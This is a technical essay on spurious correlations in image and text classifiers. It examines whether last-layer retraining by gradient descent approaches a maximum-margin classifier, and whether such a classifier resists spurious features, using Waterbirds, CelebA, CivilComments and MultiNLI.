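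A simpler explanation is that blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the overall color of the background. A network that uses both cues would then rely on the background, which gives the right answer for majority images and the wrong one for minority images, whether or not the network had memorized anything. Blurring new minority images that the network classifies correctly would help separate the two explanations. If the network's predictions for these images changed just as often, memorization would not be the reason. Kumar used one dataset and one random seed.

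Fazla and Hashemi use the total loss on an example during training as a proxy for memorization. This proxy has a similar weakness when applied to an ordinary network. By their theorem, minority examples start with a high loss, so their total loss will tend to be high even if the network later learns to recognize the bird. They train separate models for core and spurious features partly because a single score mixes the difficulty of the two.

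Memorization can't be the full explanation either. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority examples from the training set, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 31.9% on Waterbirds and from 55.6% to 8.4% on CivilComments. If ERM had only memorized those examples, removing them would hardly have changed its accuracy on new ones, so networks evidently learn something general from the few minority examples in training. This result also counts against complete collapse, since in the four-point dataset the collapsed classifier gets every new minority image wrong whether or not it was trained on minority images.

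Partial memorization might still explain some of the "free lunch" that LaBonte and colleagues found on CivilComments. Their baseline balanced the classes by drawing each toxic comment about eight times as often as each neutral one, which gave the network many chances to memorize the toxic comments. If it did memorize them, retraining the last layer on the same comments would add little, while retraining on new ones would fit the layer to the features the network produces for toxic comments it hasn't memorized. This explanation matches their results but is still a conjecture. A direct test would compare the baseline's accuracy on toxic comments from its training set with its accuracy on new ones.

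## How gradient descent favours the maximum-margin classifier, and whether retraining gets there

Claim 4 of the hypothesis is that training the new last layer by gradient descent on held-out features, with no penalty on the weights, approaches the maximum-margin classifier. The theorem behind it is sound, but it requires linearly separable data, and training approaches the limit extremely slowly. Only the Waterbirds held-out set is small enough to safely assume separability, and even there Hill and colleagues found that retraining had not converged.

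### The margin theorem

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. A classifier that gets every example right can always lower its loss by doubling its weights, so the weights keep growing, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. Leaving out the offset $b$, they proved that after $t$ steps

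$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector with $y_i\, \hat w \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than $\log\log t$. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore converges to that of $\hat w$, whatever the starting weights, provided that the step size is small enough.

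The proof has four main steps.

1. Take any weights $w_*$ that separate the data. Moving along $w_*$ lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with small steps does drive the gradient to zero, which can happen only if the weights grow without limit and every example's margin $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ goes to infinity.
2. At a large margin $m$ the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and so is the example's contribution to the gradient. An example with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. As the weights grow, such ratios grow too, until only the examples nearest the boundary matter. These are the *support vectors*.
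3. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Together with the margin constraints, this property identifies the maximum-margin solution.
4. If $w = g(t)\,\hat w$, the support vectors have margin $g$, so $g$ grows at a rate of about $e^{-g}$. Solving this equation gives $g = \log t$.

The theorem fits last-layer retraining better than it fits most deep learning, because the features are frozen and the problem is logistic regression. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for three or more classes, which is needed for MultiNLI. In their experiments, momentum and random mini-batches did not change the limit, but Adam did. After two million passes through a small dataset, Adam's weights still pointed in a different direction from the maximum-margin solution. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result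 to any constant step size, including steps so large that the loss oscillates at first.

### How slowly the direction converges

The weights grow only like $\log t$, so the remainder takes a very long time to become negligible. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance between the unit vectors in the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset, and like $\log\log t/\log t$ at worst. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$.

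| Steps | Worst case, $\log\log t/\log t$ | Typical case, $1/\log t$ | Loss, $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| A million | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |
| A billion | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.000000001 |

The true distances also include a constant that depends on the data, so the table shows only how they shrink. If we ignore that constant, a distance of 0.28 is an angle of 16 degrees, and taking a million times as many steps would only reduce the distance to 0.15, an angle of just over 8 degrees, or about half.

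Such slow changes can still matter for accuracy. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR10 without a penalty, and its validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs to 8.9% after 4,000. Its validation loss more than doubled over the same period, because growing weights increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement in accuracy.

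Gradient descent can converge faster with other step sizes. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models with exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$, which is about 0.014 after a million steps. Hill and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so they did not get this faster convergence.

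### What group sizes change along the way

The four-point Waterbirds example has the maximum-margin solution $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background however unequal the groups are. Group sizes do affect the remainder $\rho(t)$, though. Late in training, the majority images pull the background weight $w_2$ up and the minority images pull it down. The two pulls cancel when

$$4555\, e^{-(w_1 + 1.5 w_2)} = 240\, e^{-(w_1 - 1.5 w_2)}$$

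which gives $w_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\log(4555/240) \approx 0.98$. The background weight therefore settles near 0.98 and never goes away. It loses its influence only because the core weight $w_1$ keeps growing like $\log t$. If the groups were equal in size, the formula would give $w_2 = 0$, and gradient descent from zero weights would point along $(1, 0)$ from its first step.

The table gives approximate values for gradient descent on the unbalanced case, starting from zero weights and using the logistic loss averaged over examples. When the steps are small, progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

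| Learning rate × steps | Angle to the maximum-margin direction | New minority images |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 53° | Wrong |
| 17 | 34° | On the boundary |
| 30 | 27° | Right |
| 300 | 12° | Right |
| 3,000 | 8° | Right |

Retraining can therefore produce a classifier that is correct on every group long before it converges. How close the classifier must get to the limit depends on the data. With a stronger background cue or noisy features, a classifier 27 degrees from the limit could still fail.

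Recent theory on early training is consistent with this. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, starts from simulations in which the weights turn toward the maximum-margin direction much sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests. Let $V$ be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction. For both the exponential and the logistic loss, Bao proved that $V$ falls roughly like a constant minus a multiple of $\log\log t$ early in training, and that this rate is tight for small steps.

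Bao's proof guarantees only rough alignment, and a classifier can meet the guarantee while still misclassifying every new minority image. If the features are scaled so that the longest has length 1, and $\gamma$ is the maximum margin on that scale, the proof guarantees that the cosine reaches about $\gamma$, or $\sqrt\gamma$ for especially favorable data. With a margin of 0.1, even $\sqrt\gamma$ is only 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. In the four-point example, $\gamma$ is 0.55, and the biased direction of the first step already exceeds it with a cosine of 0.60.

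### Whether a hyperplane can separate the held-out features

None of this applies unless the held-out features are linearly separable. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives a condition under which they must be. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane. Of the $2^n$ ways to label them with two classes, a hyperplane with an offset can produce

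$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

When $n \le d+1$, this count equals $2^n$, so every labeling is separable, even a random one. When $n = 2(d+1)$, exactly half of the labelings are separable, and the share soon drops to almost zero as $n$ grows further.

The next table applies the theorem to the held-out sets that Hill and colleagues used. The last column estimates how many of those examples the original ERM classifier would misclassify, based on the average accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues reported.

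| Benchmark | Held-out examples | Features | Separable for any labels? | Estimated ERM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 959 | 2,048 | Yes, in general position | 20 |
| CelebA | 9,933 | 2,048 | No guarantee | 470 |
| CivilComments | 22,590 | 768 | No guarantee | 1,800 |
| MultiNLI | 41,231 | 768 | No guarantee | 7,100 |

The data may still be separable without a guarantee, because ERM trains the features to tell the classes apart, which makes the real labels far easier to separate than random ones. But to separate the data exactly, a new last layer must correct every ERM error without creating others. On CivilComments, it has only 769 parameters and about 1,800 errors to correct. On MultiNLI, it has roughly twice as many parameters because there are three classes, but about 7,100 errors. Exact separation seems very unlikely on these two benchmarks and is uncertain on CelebA. The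 error counts are only a rough guide, since one change in the classifier's direction can correct many errors at once. A retrained classifier with no errors on the held-out set would prove separability, but Hill and colleagues don't report its error on that set.

The "free lunch" experiments raise the same difficulty. A random 5% of the training set is 240 examples for Waterbirds, about 8,100 for CelebA and 13,500 for CivilComments. Cover's theorem guarantees separability only for Waterbirds, where it is doubtful that retraining helped. Retraining clearly helped on CelebA and CivilComments, but the margin theorem may not apply there because the samples may not be separable.

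Even on Waterbirds, separability may mean little in practice. In Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, a ResNet-34 fine-tuned on a CelebA task had features with 99% of their variance in just three directions. If Waterbirds features are similar, a hyperplane that fits the hardest examples must rely on directions in which the features barely vary. The margin is then tiny, and progress can be very slow. Bao's upper bound on the loss after time $t$, for the exponential loss, is

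$$\frac{1}{1/L(0) + \gamma^2 t}$$

where $L(0)$ is the initial loss. Reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the time that this bound requires 100 times as long.

### When no hyperplane separates the data

Hill and colleagues cite Ji and Telgarsky for the non-separable case, but the result there is different. In Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, the data divide into a part that a hyperplane can separate and a remainder that it cannot. Let $S$ be the space that the remainder spans. Within $S$, the loss on the remainder has a single finite minimum $\bar v$, and the weights converge to it. Outside $S$, they keep growing in a fixed direction $\bar u$ that is determined by the separable part. The weights thus approach the ray

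$$\{\bar v + r\,\bar u : r \ge 0\}$$

and the finite part converges at a rate of $(\log t)^2/\sqrt t$, much faster than the direction does on separable data.

If the remainder spans the whole feature space, there is no growing part, and gradient descent converges to the ordinary minimum of the logistic loss. In that case, no maximum-margin classifier exists. CivilComments could easily be such a case, with over 22,000 comments and only 768 features.

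This changes what the proportions of the data do. Suppose that the two classes are equal in size, that the core cue is $\pm 1$ and has the right sign for 90% of examples, and that the background cue is $\pm 1$ and has the right sign for 95%. The two cues make their errors independently. No hyperplane can separate these data, because examples with identical cues have different labels. With unlimited data, the logistic loss has its minimum at the weights

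$$w_1 = \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20, \qquad w_2 = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

An example with the right core cue and the wrong background scores $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.74$ and is misclassified. More training doesn't help, because these weights already minimise the loss. But if the groups are balanced, the background has the right sign only half the time, so its weight becomes $\log 1 = 0$.

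Group proportions thus affect the path gradient descent takes, but they affect the final classifier only when the data are not separable. Claim 4 can therefore explain gains from retraining on an unbalanced held-out set only if the data are separable.

### The convergence test

Hill and colleagues tested claim 4 directly. They retrained the last layer on the held-out set, fitted a support vector machine (SVM) to the same features, and tracked the distance

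$$\left\| \frac{w_{\text{retrained}}}{\|w_{\text{retrained}}\|} - \frac{w_{\text{SVM}}}{\|w_{\text{SVM}}\|} \right\|$$

This distance is 0 if the two weight vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. The learning rate was 0.001, and each curve averages three random seeds. The retrained classifier had not converged after ten times the standard number of training steps. The main text describes this test for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but the plot's caption also lists MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues got the same result with a Swin-Tiny on the two image benchmarks.

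These runs took ten times as many steps as a standard run, but at a tenth of the 0.01 learning rate that Hill and colleagues used in their other retraining experiments. As long as both rates are small enough, the weights moved only about as far as they would in one standard run. The test therefore shows that ordinary retraining stops short of the SVM direction, which is enough to count against claim 4, but it doesn't show what a run ten times as long at the usual rate would do.

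Theory suggests that such a run would also fall short. If retraining used batches of 32, as ERM did, a standard Waterbirds run takes about 3,000 steps. Extending it to 30,000 lowers $1/\log t$ only from 0.125 to 0.097, about a fifth. The theorem predicts a lack of convergence for any run of practical length, so the experiment mainly confirms that the constants are not unusually favorable.

A further problem is that Hill and colleagues define the comparison classifier as a hard-margin SVM, which has no solution on non-separable data. If some of the held-out sets are not separable, the software must have fitted a soft-margin SVM, which allows margin violations but penalises them. Gradient descent on the logistic loss does not generally converge to that classifier, so the distance would stay above zero however long training lasted. On CivilComments in particular, the curve could reflect the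 lack of a maximum-margin solution rather than slow convergence.

The offset $b$ can also make the two directions differ on separable data. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent treats the offset as one more weight, so its limit minimizes $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, while the standard SVM minimizes $\|w\|^2$ alone. With one landbird at features $(3, 0.5)$ and one waterbird at $(1, -0.5)$, the SVM weights point along $(1, 0.5)$. The gradient descent weights approach the direction $(0.2, 0.5)$, 42 degrees away, because the first feature averages 2 and putting weight on it requires a large offset.

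ResNet-50 features are never negative, so their averages are above zero, which could make this effect substantial. Kirichenko and colleagues centered each feature before retraining, which removes the effect in the two-point example. Hill and colleagues don't mention centering, so part of the distance they measured on Waterbirds may be permanent.

These problems make the size of the distance hard to interpret, but claim 4 is still false. Retraining doesn't produce the standard maximum-margin classifier, whether because training is too slow, the data are not separable, or the offset changes the limit. A weaker claim could still be true, that retraining moves the classifier far enough in that direction to help minority groups. Hill and colleagues' distance measure can't rule this out, since in the four-point example a classifier still 27 degrees from the limit gets every group right.

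### What loss weights reveal

Loss weights provide another way to check whether retraining has reached the separable limit. Suppose that an engineer multiplies the loss on some examples by $c$. At a large margin $m$, each of these examples then contributes

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}$$

to the gradient, as if its margin were smaller by $\log c$. For a weight of 19 this is a shift of 2.9. The margins grow without limit on separable data, so a fixed shift eventually stops mattering. Weighting the minority images by 19 in the four-point example would remove the background weight from the start, but training without weights ends in the same direction. If weights change the result of an actual retraining run, that run has not reached the limit.

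Stromberg and colleagues summarize two earlier studies that found loss weights have weak or vanishing effects in large models. Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that the weights affect larger networks less than smaller ones. Xu and co-authors found in 2021 that the weights don't change the classifier that common losses eventually produce, though they can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

In last-layer retraining, however, weights clearly matter. Balancing classes by sampling has the same average effect as weighting, and it greatly improved LaBonte and colleagues' retraining results on CelebA, though they also used a penalty. Hill and colleagues used no penalty and found that retraining without class balancing never clearly beat ERM without class balancing. But when they started from a CelebA network that did poorly after weighted ERM, retraining with any of three class-balancing methods,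 including loss weights, matched the best ERM result. The retrained last layer was evidently still sensitive to weights, as one would expect if it was far from the limit or if no such limit existed.

Stromberg and colleagues explain this by the size of the retraining problem. They note that the retraining data are often not separable, and that the number of examples is often similar to the number of features. In their model, each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of retraining examples, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the smaller and larger class. For the squared-error loss, with $d$ and $n$ both large, they derived the weight on the smaller class that makes the two classes' error rates equal:

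$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{d/n}{2\pi_+ - d/n}$$

The first term, the ratio of the class sizes, is the usual choice. The second corrects for limited data and disappears as $n$ grows. The formula applies only if $d/n$ is less than $2\pi_+$. Above that threshold, no weight makes the two error rates equal, and the best strategy in the model is to raise the weight without limit.

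If the smaller class makes up 0.2 of the data and $d/n$ is also 0.2, the usual weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, but the formula gives

$$4 + 3 \times \frac{0.2}{0.4 - 0.2} = 7$$

Stromberg and colleagues illustrate this case with class means four standard deviations apart and describe the weight of 7 as strongly better than 4. Solving their equations gives a much smaller difference than that suggests.

| Method | Error on smaller class | Error on larger class |
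|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding data until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Compared with no weighting, a weight of 4 removes about 40% of the errors on the smaller class. Raising the weight to 7 equalizes the classes' error rates but lowers the worst error by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Discarding data also equalizes the error rates, but at a much higher level, because it leaves fewer examples to fit the same number of features. The large effect of using any weights is the important result for claim 4.

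The formula is not always optimal, because its derivation assumes that raising a class's weight always lowers that class's error and raises the other's. When the classes are very far apart, leaving them unweighted can do better, although both error rates are then tiny.

Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on real images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 to recognize straight hair in CelebA, a label that applies to 21% of the images, and retrained its last layer on random subsets of the validation data. With 20 images, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual ratio. With 1,000 images, the two weights were nearly the same, and neither was the best available.

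To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues replaced the number of features with an *effective dimension*, the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance. They call this way of choosing the dimension heuristic. The choice can greatly change the weight the formula gives. On Hill and colleagues' CelebA held-out set, where 15% of people are blond, the weight is about 15 with all 2,048 features but 5.5 with an effective dimension of three.

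Their theory also differs from the setting of claim 4. It balances classes, not groups within a class, and it uses squared-error loss, which has a finite minimum here even if the data are separable, so gradient descent does not drift slowly toward a maximum margin. The theory shows that weighting can work when examples outnumber features, but it does not show that logistic retraining on any particular benchmark is outside the separable limit. The class-balancing results on CelebA are better evidence for that.

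### Retraining with an explicit penalty

DFR minimizes a loss with an L1 penalty, so its solution doesn't rely on implicit bias or depend on how long gradient descent has run. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosset and co-authors showing that, on separable data, the solution to such a penalized problem approaches a maximum-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. With an L1 penalty, that classifier is the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, not the smallest squared length. At any fixed penalty strength, the solution is generally not a maximum-margin classifier of either kind, so DFR's large gains don't depend on gradient descent approaching the maximum margin.

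## Whether a maximum-margin classifier resists spurious features

Even if retraining reached the maximum-margin classifier, minority groups would benefit only if this classifier resisted the spurious feature, as claim 5 states. Theory supports the claim when the groups are equal in size. When they are unequal, noise in the features tilts the classifier toward the spurious feature, slightly if there are few features but often severely if there are many. Hill and colleagues tested the claim by comparing margins with accuracy, which is too indirect to settle it.

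### The theorem behind the claim

Claim 5 rests on work by Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022). In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, they set out to explain why worst-group accuracy often rises when researchers discard examples until all groups are the same size. Their model adds noise to the four-point dataset. An example with label $y = \pm 1$ and background $a = \pm 1$ has the features

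$$x = y\mu + a\psi + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the core direction, $\psi$ is the spurious direction at right angles to it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that follows the same distribution in every group and every direction. Each of the two majority groups has $p$ examples, and each of the two minority groups has $m$. Weights along $\mu$ give the best possible worst-group accuracy. Weights along $\mu + \psi$ would be ideal if there were no minority examples at all, and Chaudhuri and colleagues call the result the spurious classifier.

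The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each group. Let $X(n)$ be the typical distance from a group's mean to the farthest of its $n$ examples in a given direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved two results for large datasets.

- If $\dfrac{X(p) - X(m)}{2\|\psi\|}$ goes to zero, the maximum-margin weights converge to the robust direction $\mu$.
- If $X(p) - X(m)$ stays above $2\|\psi\|$ by a small allowance for chance, the weights converge to the spurious direction $\mu + \psi$. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal then lowers the worst-group error.

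Bounded noise, such as uniform noise, satisfies the first condition because large and small groups both extend almost to the bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a larger group extends farther and the second condition can hold.

Hill and colleagues' workshop description presents this as a result about subsampled data, which is only part of what the theory covers. Groups of equal size have equal extremes, so the classifier is robust with either kind of noise. The theory also covers unbalanced data, but there it guarantees robustness only if the extremes of the large and small groups are close enough.

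With Gaussian noise, the second condition holds only if the minority groups grow much more slowly than the majority groups. If the proportions stay fixed, $X(p) - X(m)$ shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, so the classifier eventually becomes robust, but only with an enormous amount of data. The leading term of $X(n)$ is $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, which is 4.0 for the 3,498 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set and 2.8 for the 56 waterbirds on land. The expected values are lower, about 3.6 and 2.3. With a hundred times as many images in each group, the gap between them would fall only from about 1.3 to 0.9.

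### A small tilt when features are few

A rough calculation shows how much this gap matters. Treat each group in two dimensions as a disk, with radius $R$ for the majority groups and $r$ for the minority groups. If the weights are at an angle $\theta$ to the core direction, the nearest majority and minority examples lie at these distances from the boundary:

$$\|\mu\|\cos\theta + \|\psi\|\sin\theta - R, \qquad \|\mu\|\cos\theta - \|\psi\|\sin\theta - r$$

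Without a tilt, the majority examples are nearer, because $R$ is larger than $r$. Tilting the weights toward the background moves the majority examples away from the boundary and the minority examples closer to it. The margin is widest where the two distances are equal, at

$$\sin\theta = \frac{R - r}{2\|\psi\|}$$

unless the weights reach the spurious direction first. This explains why group sizes had no effect in the noiseless example, where both radii were zero.

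When $R = 3.6$, $r = 2.3$ and $\|\mu\| = 4$, all in standard deviations of the noise, the core feature alone is just strong enough to separate the classes. At these values, the tilt does the most harm when $\|\psi\|$ is about 1.7. The weights are then 23 degrees from the core direction, and the error on new minority images rises from 0.003% to 0.12%. A stronger background cue gives a smaller tilt, about 12 degrees when $\|\psi\|$ is 3, because each degree of tilt then reduces the minority groups' margin by more.

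The error stays small because the data are separable. A boundary that correctly classifies all 56 training images of waterbirds on land must lie at least about 2.3 standard deviations from their mean, so it misclassifies at most about 1% of new ones. The fifth of the Waterbirds training set that Hill and colleagues held out has only about 11 such images, which would raise the limit to about 6%. Noise in a few features therefore makes claim 5 false in the strict sense, but it can't produce the 25% to 40% error rates of ERM networks on the worst group.

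Chaudhuri and colleagues also fitted last layers to real features, using Adam instead of a maximum-margin solver. They compared fitting on all the training data with fitting on a group-balanced subset, first using all 2,048 ResNet-50 features and then using only the four combinations of features that varied most, which accounted for about 99% of the variance. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

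| Benchmark | Features | All training data | Group-balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 63 | 88 |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 66 | 89 |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 36 | 83 |
| CelebA | 4 | 40 | 83 |

Balancing clearly works here, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why. With four features, the CelebA classifier was 95% accurate on average. Its four weights and one offset could hardly have classified all 162,770 training images correctly, so there was almost certainly no maximum-margin classifier to converge to. Group proportions matter on such data because they move the minimum of the logistic loss. On Waterbirds, the network had already trained on the images used to fit the last layer, so differences between the features of those images and the features of new ones may explain some of the errors.

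Chaudhuri and colleagues also plotted the features and found that the groups' distributions had longer tails than a uniform distribution. They conclude only that the effect their theory describes might contribute to the success of discarding data.

### Hard examples in large groups

Nagarajan and colleagues pointed out that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background in the four-point dataset but not in real images. They split the MNIST digits into two classes, turned each image into a large number of random features, and added one two-valued spurious feature. The classes were linearly separable without it. As they strengthened the spurious feature's correlation with the label in training, the maximum-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on test images where the correlation was reversed. They found the same on CIFAR10.

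Their explanation is that larger groups contain harder examples. Suppose that the hardest majority image in each class shows an unusual bird, with a core feature of only 0.2 in the direction of its label, while every minority image has the usual value of 1. Let the spurious feature be $\pm 1$. The weights must satisfy

$$0.2w_1 + w_2 \ge 1, \qquad w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$$

for the hardest majority image and the minority images respectively. A classifier that ignores the background needs $w_1 = 5$ to give the hard bird a margin of 1. But the weights $(1.67, 0.67)$ also satisfy both conditions, and their length is only 1.8. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest solution, so it uses the background to classify the hard majority birds. It then misclassifies any new minority image whose core feature is below 0.4.

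Adding a thousand copies of the same landbird would not change the maximum-margin solution, as in the noiseless example, but adding a thousand different landbirds probably would, because some would be harder to recognize than any of the few minority birds. Group sizes can therefore affect the solution on real data, which weakens the hypothesis as an answer to the "free lunch" puzzle.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew* and measure it with two classifiers that use only the core features. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and $w_{\min}$ the shortest weights that do so for the minority examples. If the spurious feature is $\pm 1$ and independent of the core features within each class, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

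$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1$$

In the example with the unusual bird, the ratio $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 0.2, so the spurious weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ must lie between 0.11 and 4, and its true value is 0.67. The lower bound is positive only when the ratio is below 1/4. Reversing the spurious feature reduces an example's margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified once $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds 1/2. The theorem guarantees a weight that large only for ratios below 1/16. When the ratio is close to 1, as it should be for groups of similar size and difficulty, the upper bound keeps the spurious weight close to zero.

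Nagarajan and colleagues showed that $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ grows with the number of images on MNIST and CIFAR10, but they did not prove that it must. They suspect that it grows because larger samples include rarer and harder cases. Chaudhuri and colleagues' result on extremes gives conditions under which this happens. Neither team measured the ratio on the held-out features of the retraining benchmarks.

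### Many features and memorized examples

Separability limits the harm only when examples greatly outnumber features. With more features than examples, a classifier can fit every minority image in the held-out set through details peculiar to that image, and so still fail on new ones. The theorems by Chaudhuri and colleagues don't cover this case because their proofs require the extremes to be similar in all directions at once. That is impossible here, since the examples don't vary at all in some directions. Hill and colleagues' Waterbirds held-out set has fewer images than features, so the theorems don't apply to it.

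Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment closer to this situation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They passed the Waterbirds images through a ResNet-18 that had never trained on them, so the features could not have collapsed. They then expanded these features into up to 10,000 random combinations and fitted a logistic regression without a penalty, weighting the loss so that every group had equal influence. For CelebA, they trained whole ResNet-10 networks of different widths with similar weighting. The table gives worst-group error in percent.

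| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, enough features for zero training error | 0 | 42.4 at best |
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks with zero training error | 0 | over 60 |

The Waterbirds result counts strongly against claim 5. The features were uncollapsed, and the models with enough of them separated the training data. Under these conditions, gradient descent should drift toward the maximum-margin solution. Yet these models were less robust than a small model that made mistakes on the training set. The test is imperfect because Sagawa and colleagues did not check how close the fits came to the maximum-margin solution, and because features from a network never trained on the birds may describe them less well than the features used in retraining.

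Sagawa and colleagues explain the failure by the weight norm that memorization requires. Fitting an example through its individual details increases the norm, so the minimum-norm solution memorizes as few examples as possible. Suppose that the core feature, the bird, would by itself misclassify 10% of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or about 480. The background misclassifies only the 240 minority images, so a model that relied on it would have fewer images to memorize and could have a smaller norm. If the groups were equal in size, the background would misclassify half the images, and relying on the bird would give the smaller norm.

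Simulations supported this account. The researchers generated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in majority groups, with 100 core features that were much noisier than the 100 spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models leveled off at about 55%. Large models became the most robust when the researchers either replaced the spurious features with pure noise or kept them but made the groups equal in size. With unequal groups, large models did worse than small ones only if the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

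Discarding majority examples prevented the failure, but weighting the loss did not. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group. One would expect discarding and weighting to differ in this way near the maximum-margin limit, because that limit depends on which examples are in the dataset but not on their weights.

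A maximum-margin classifier can favor a spurious feature even when the core feature is not noisy. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyzes a linear task in which the core feature determines the label perfectly, so the shortcut adds no information. The maximum-margin classifier still depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the model has no more parameters than there are examples. The paper proposes loss functions that favor equal margins for all examples. In the four-point dataset, equal margins force the background weight to zero, since otherwise majority and minority images would have different margins. These losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks, which suggests that the preference for large margins contributes to shortcut learning in real networks too.

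In regression, the incentive to use spurious features doesn't depend on margins. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve predictions on new data from the training distribution.

### The correlation between margins and accuracy

To test claim 5, Hill and colleagues checked their prediction that a group's smallest margin on the held-out set should track its test accuracy. They calculated one correlation coefficient for each group. In the workshop paper, they also tried the average margin. The table gives the range of coefficients across the groups in each benchmark.

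| Benchmark | Larger networks, minimum margin | Small networks, minimum margin | Small networks, average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | −0.03 to 0.38 | −0.42 to 0.66 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.82 to 0.93 |

With a Swin-Tiny, the coefficients for the minimum margin were 0.16 to 0.23 on Waterbirds and 0.30 to 0.47 on CelebA. In the journal version, Hill and colleagues conclude that the minimum margin doesn't predict a group's accuracy well. That conclusion fits CivilComments, but the CelebA coefficients are moderate, and nearly all the coefficients outside CivilComments are positive.

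The coefficients are hard to interpret, partly because it is unclear how many measurements each one summarizes. Hill and colleagues say they computed them across three random seeds. With one point per seed, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would give a coefficient with an absolute value above 0.53 about 65% of the time. None of the 18 coefficients for the larger networks is that large, so each run probably contributed several measurements, perhaps from different stages of retraining. If so, the coefficients partly reflect how margins and accuracy change during training.

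Hill and colleagues define the margin as $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ without dividing by $\|w\|$, so it is a score and not a distance. Doubling the weights and the offset doubles every margin but changes no prediction. The weights grow during retraining without a penalty, so the measured margins can grow even if the boundary doesn't move. The formula also assumes two classes, and neither version of the paper explains how it applies to MultiNLI, which has three.

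They also take the minimum only over examples that the classifier gets right. On data that no hyperplane separates, this removes most of the useful information. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of a group and one that misclassifies 40% can both have a correctly classified example almost on the boundary, and so almost the same minimum margin. So the weak correlations on CivilComments, where exact separation is very unlikely, would be unsurprising whether or not claim 5 is true.

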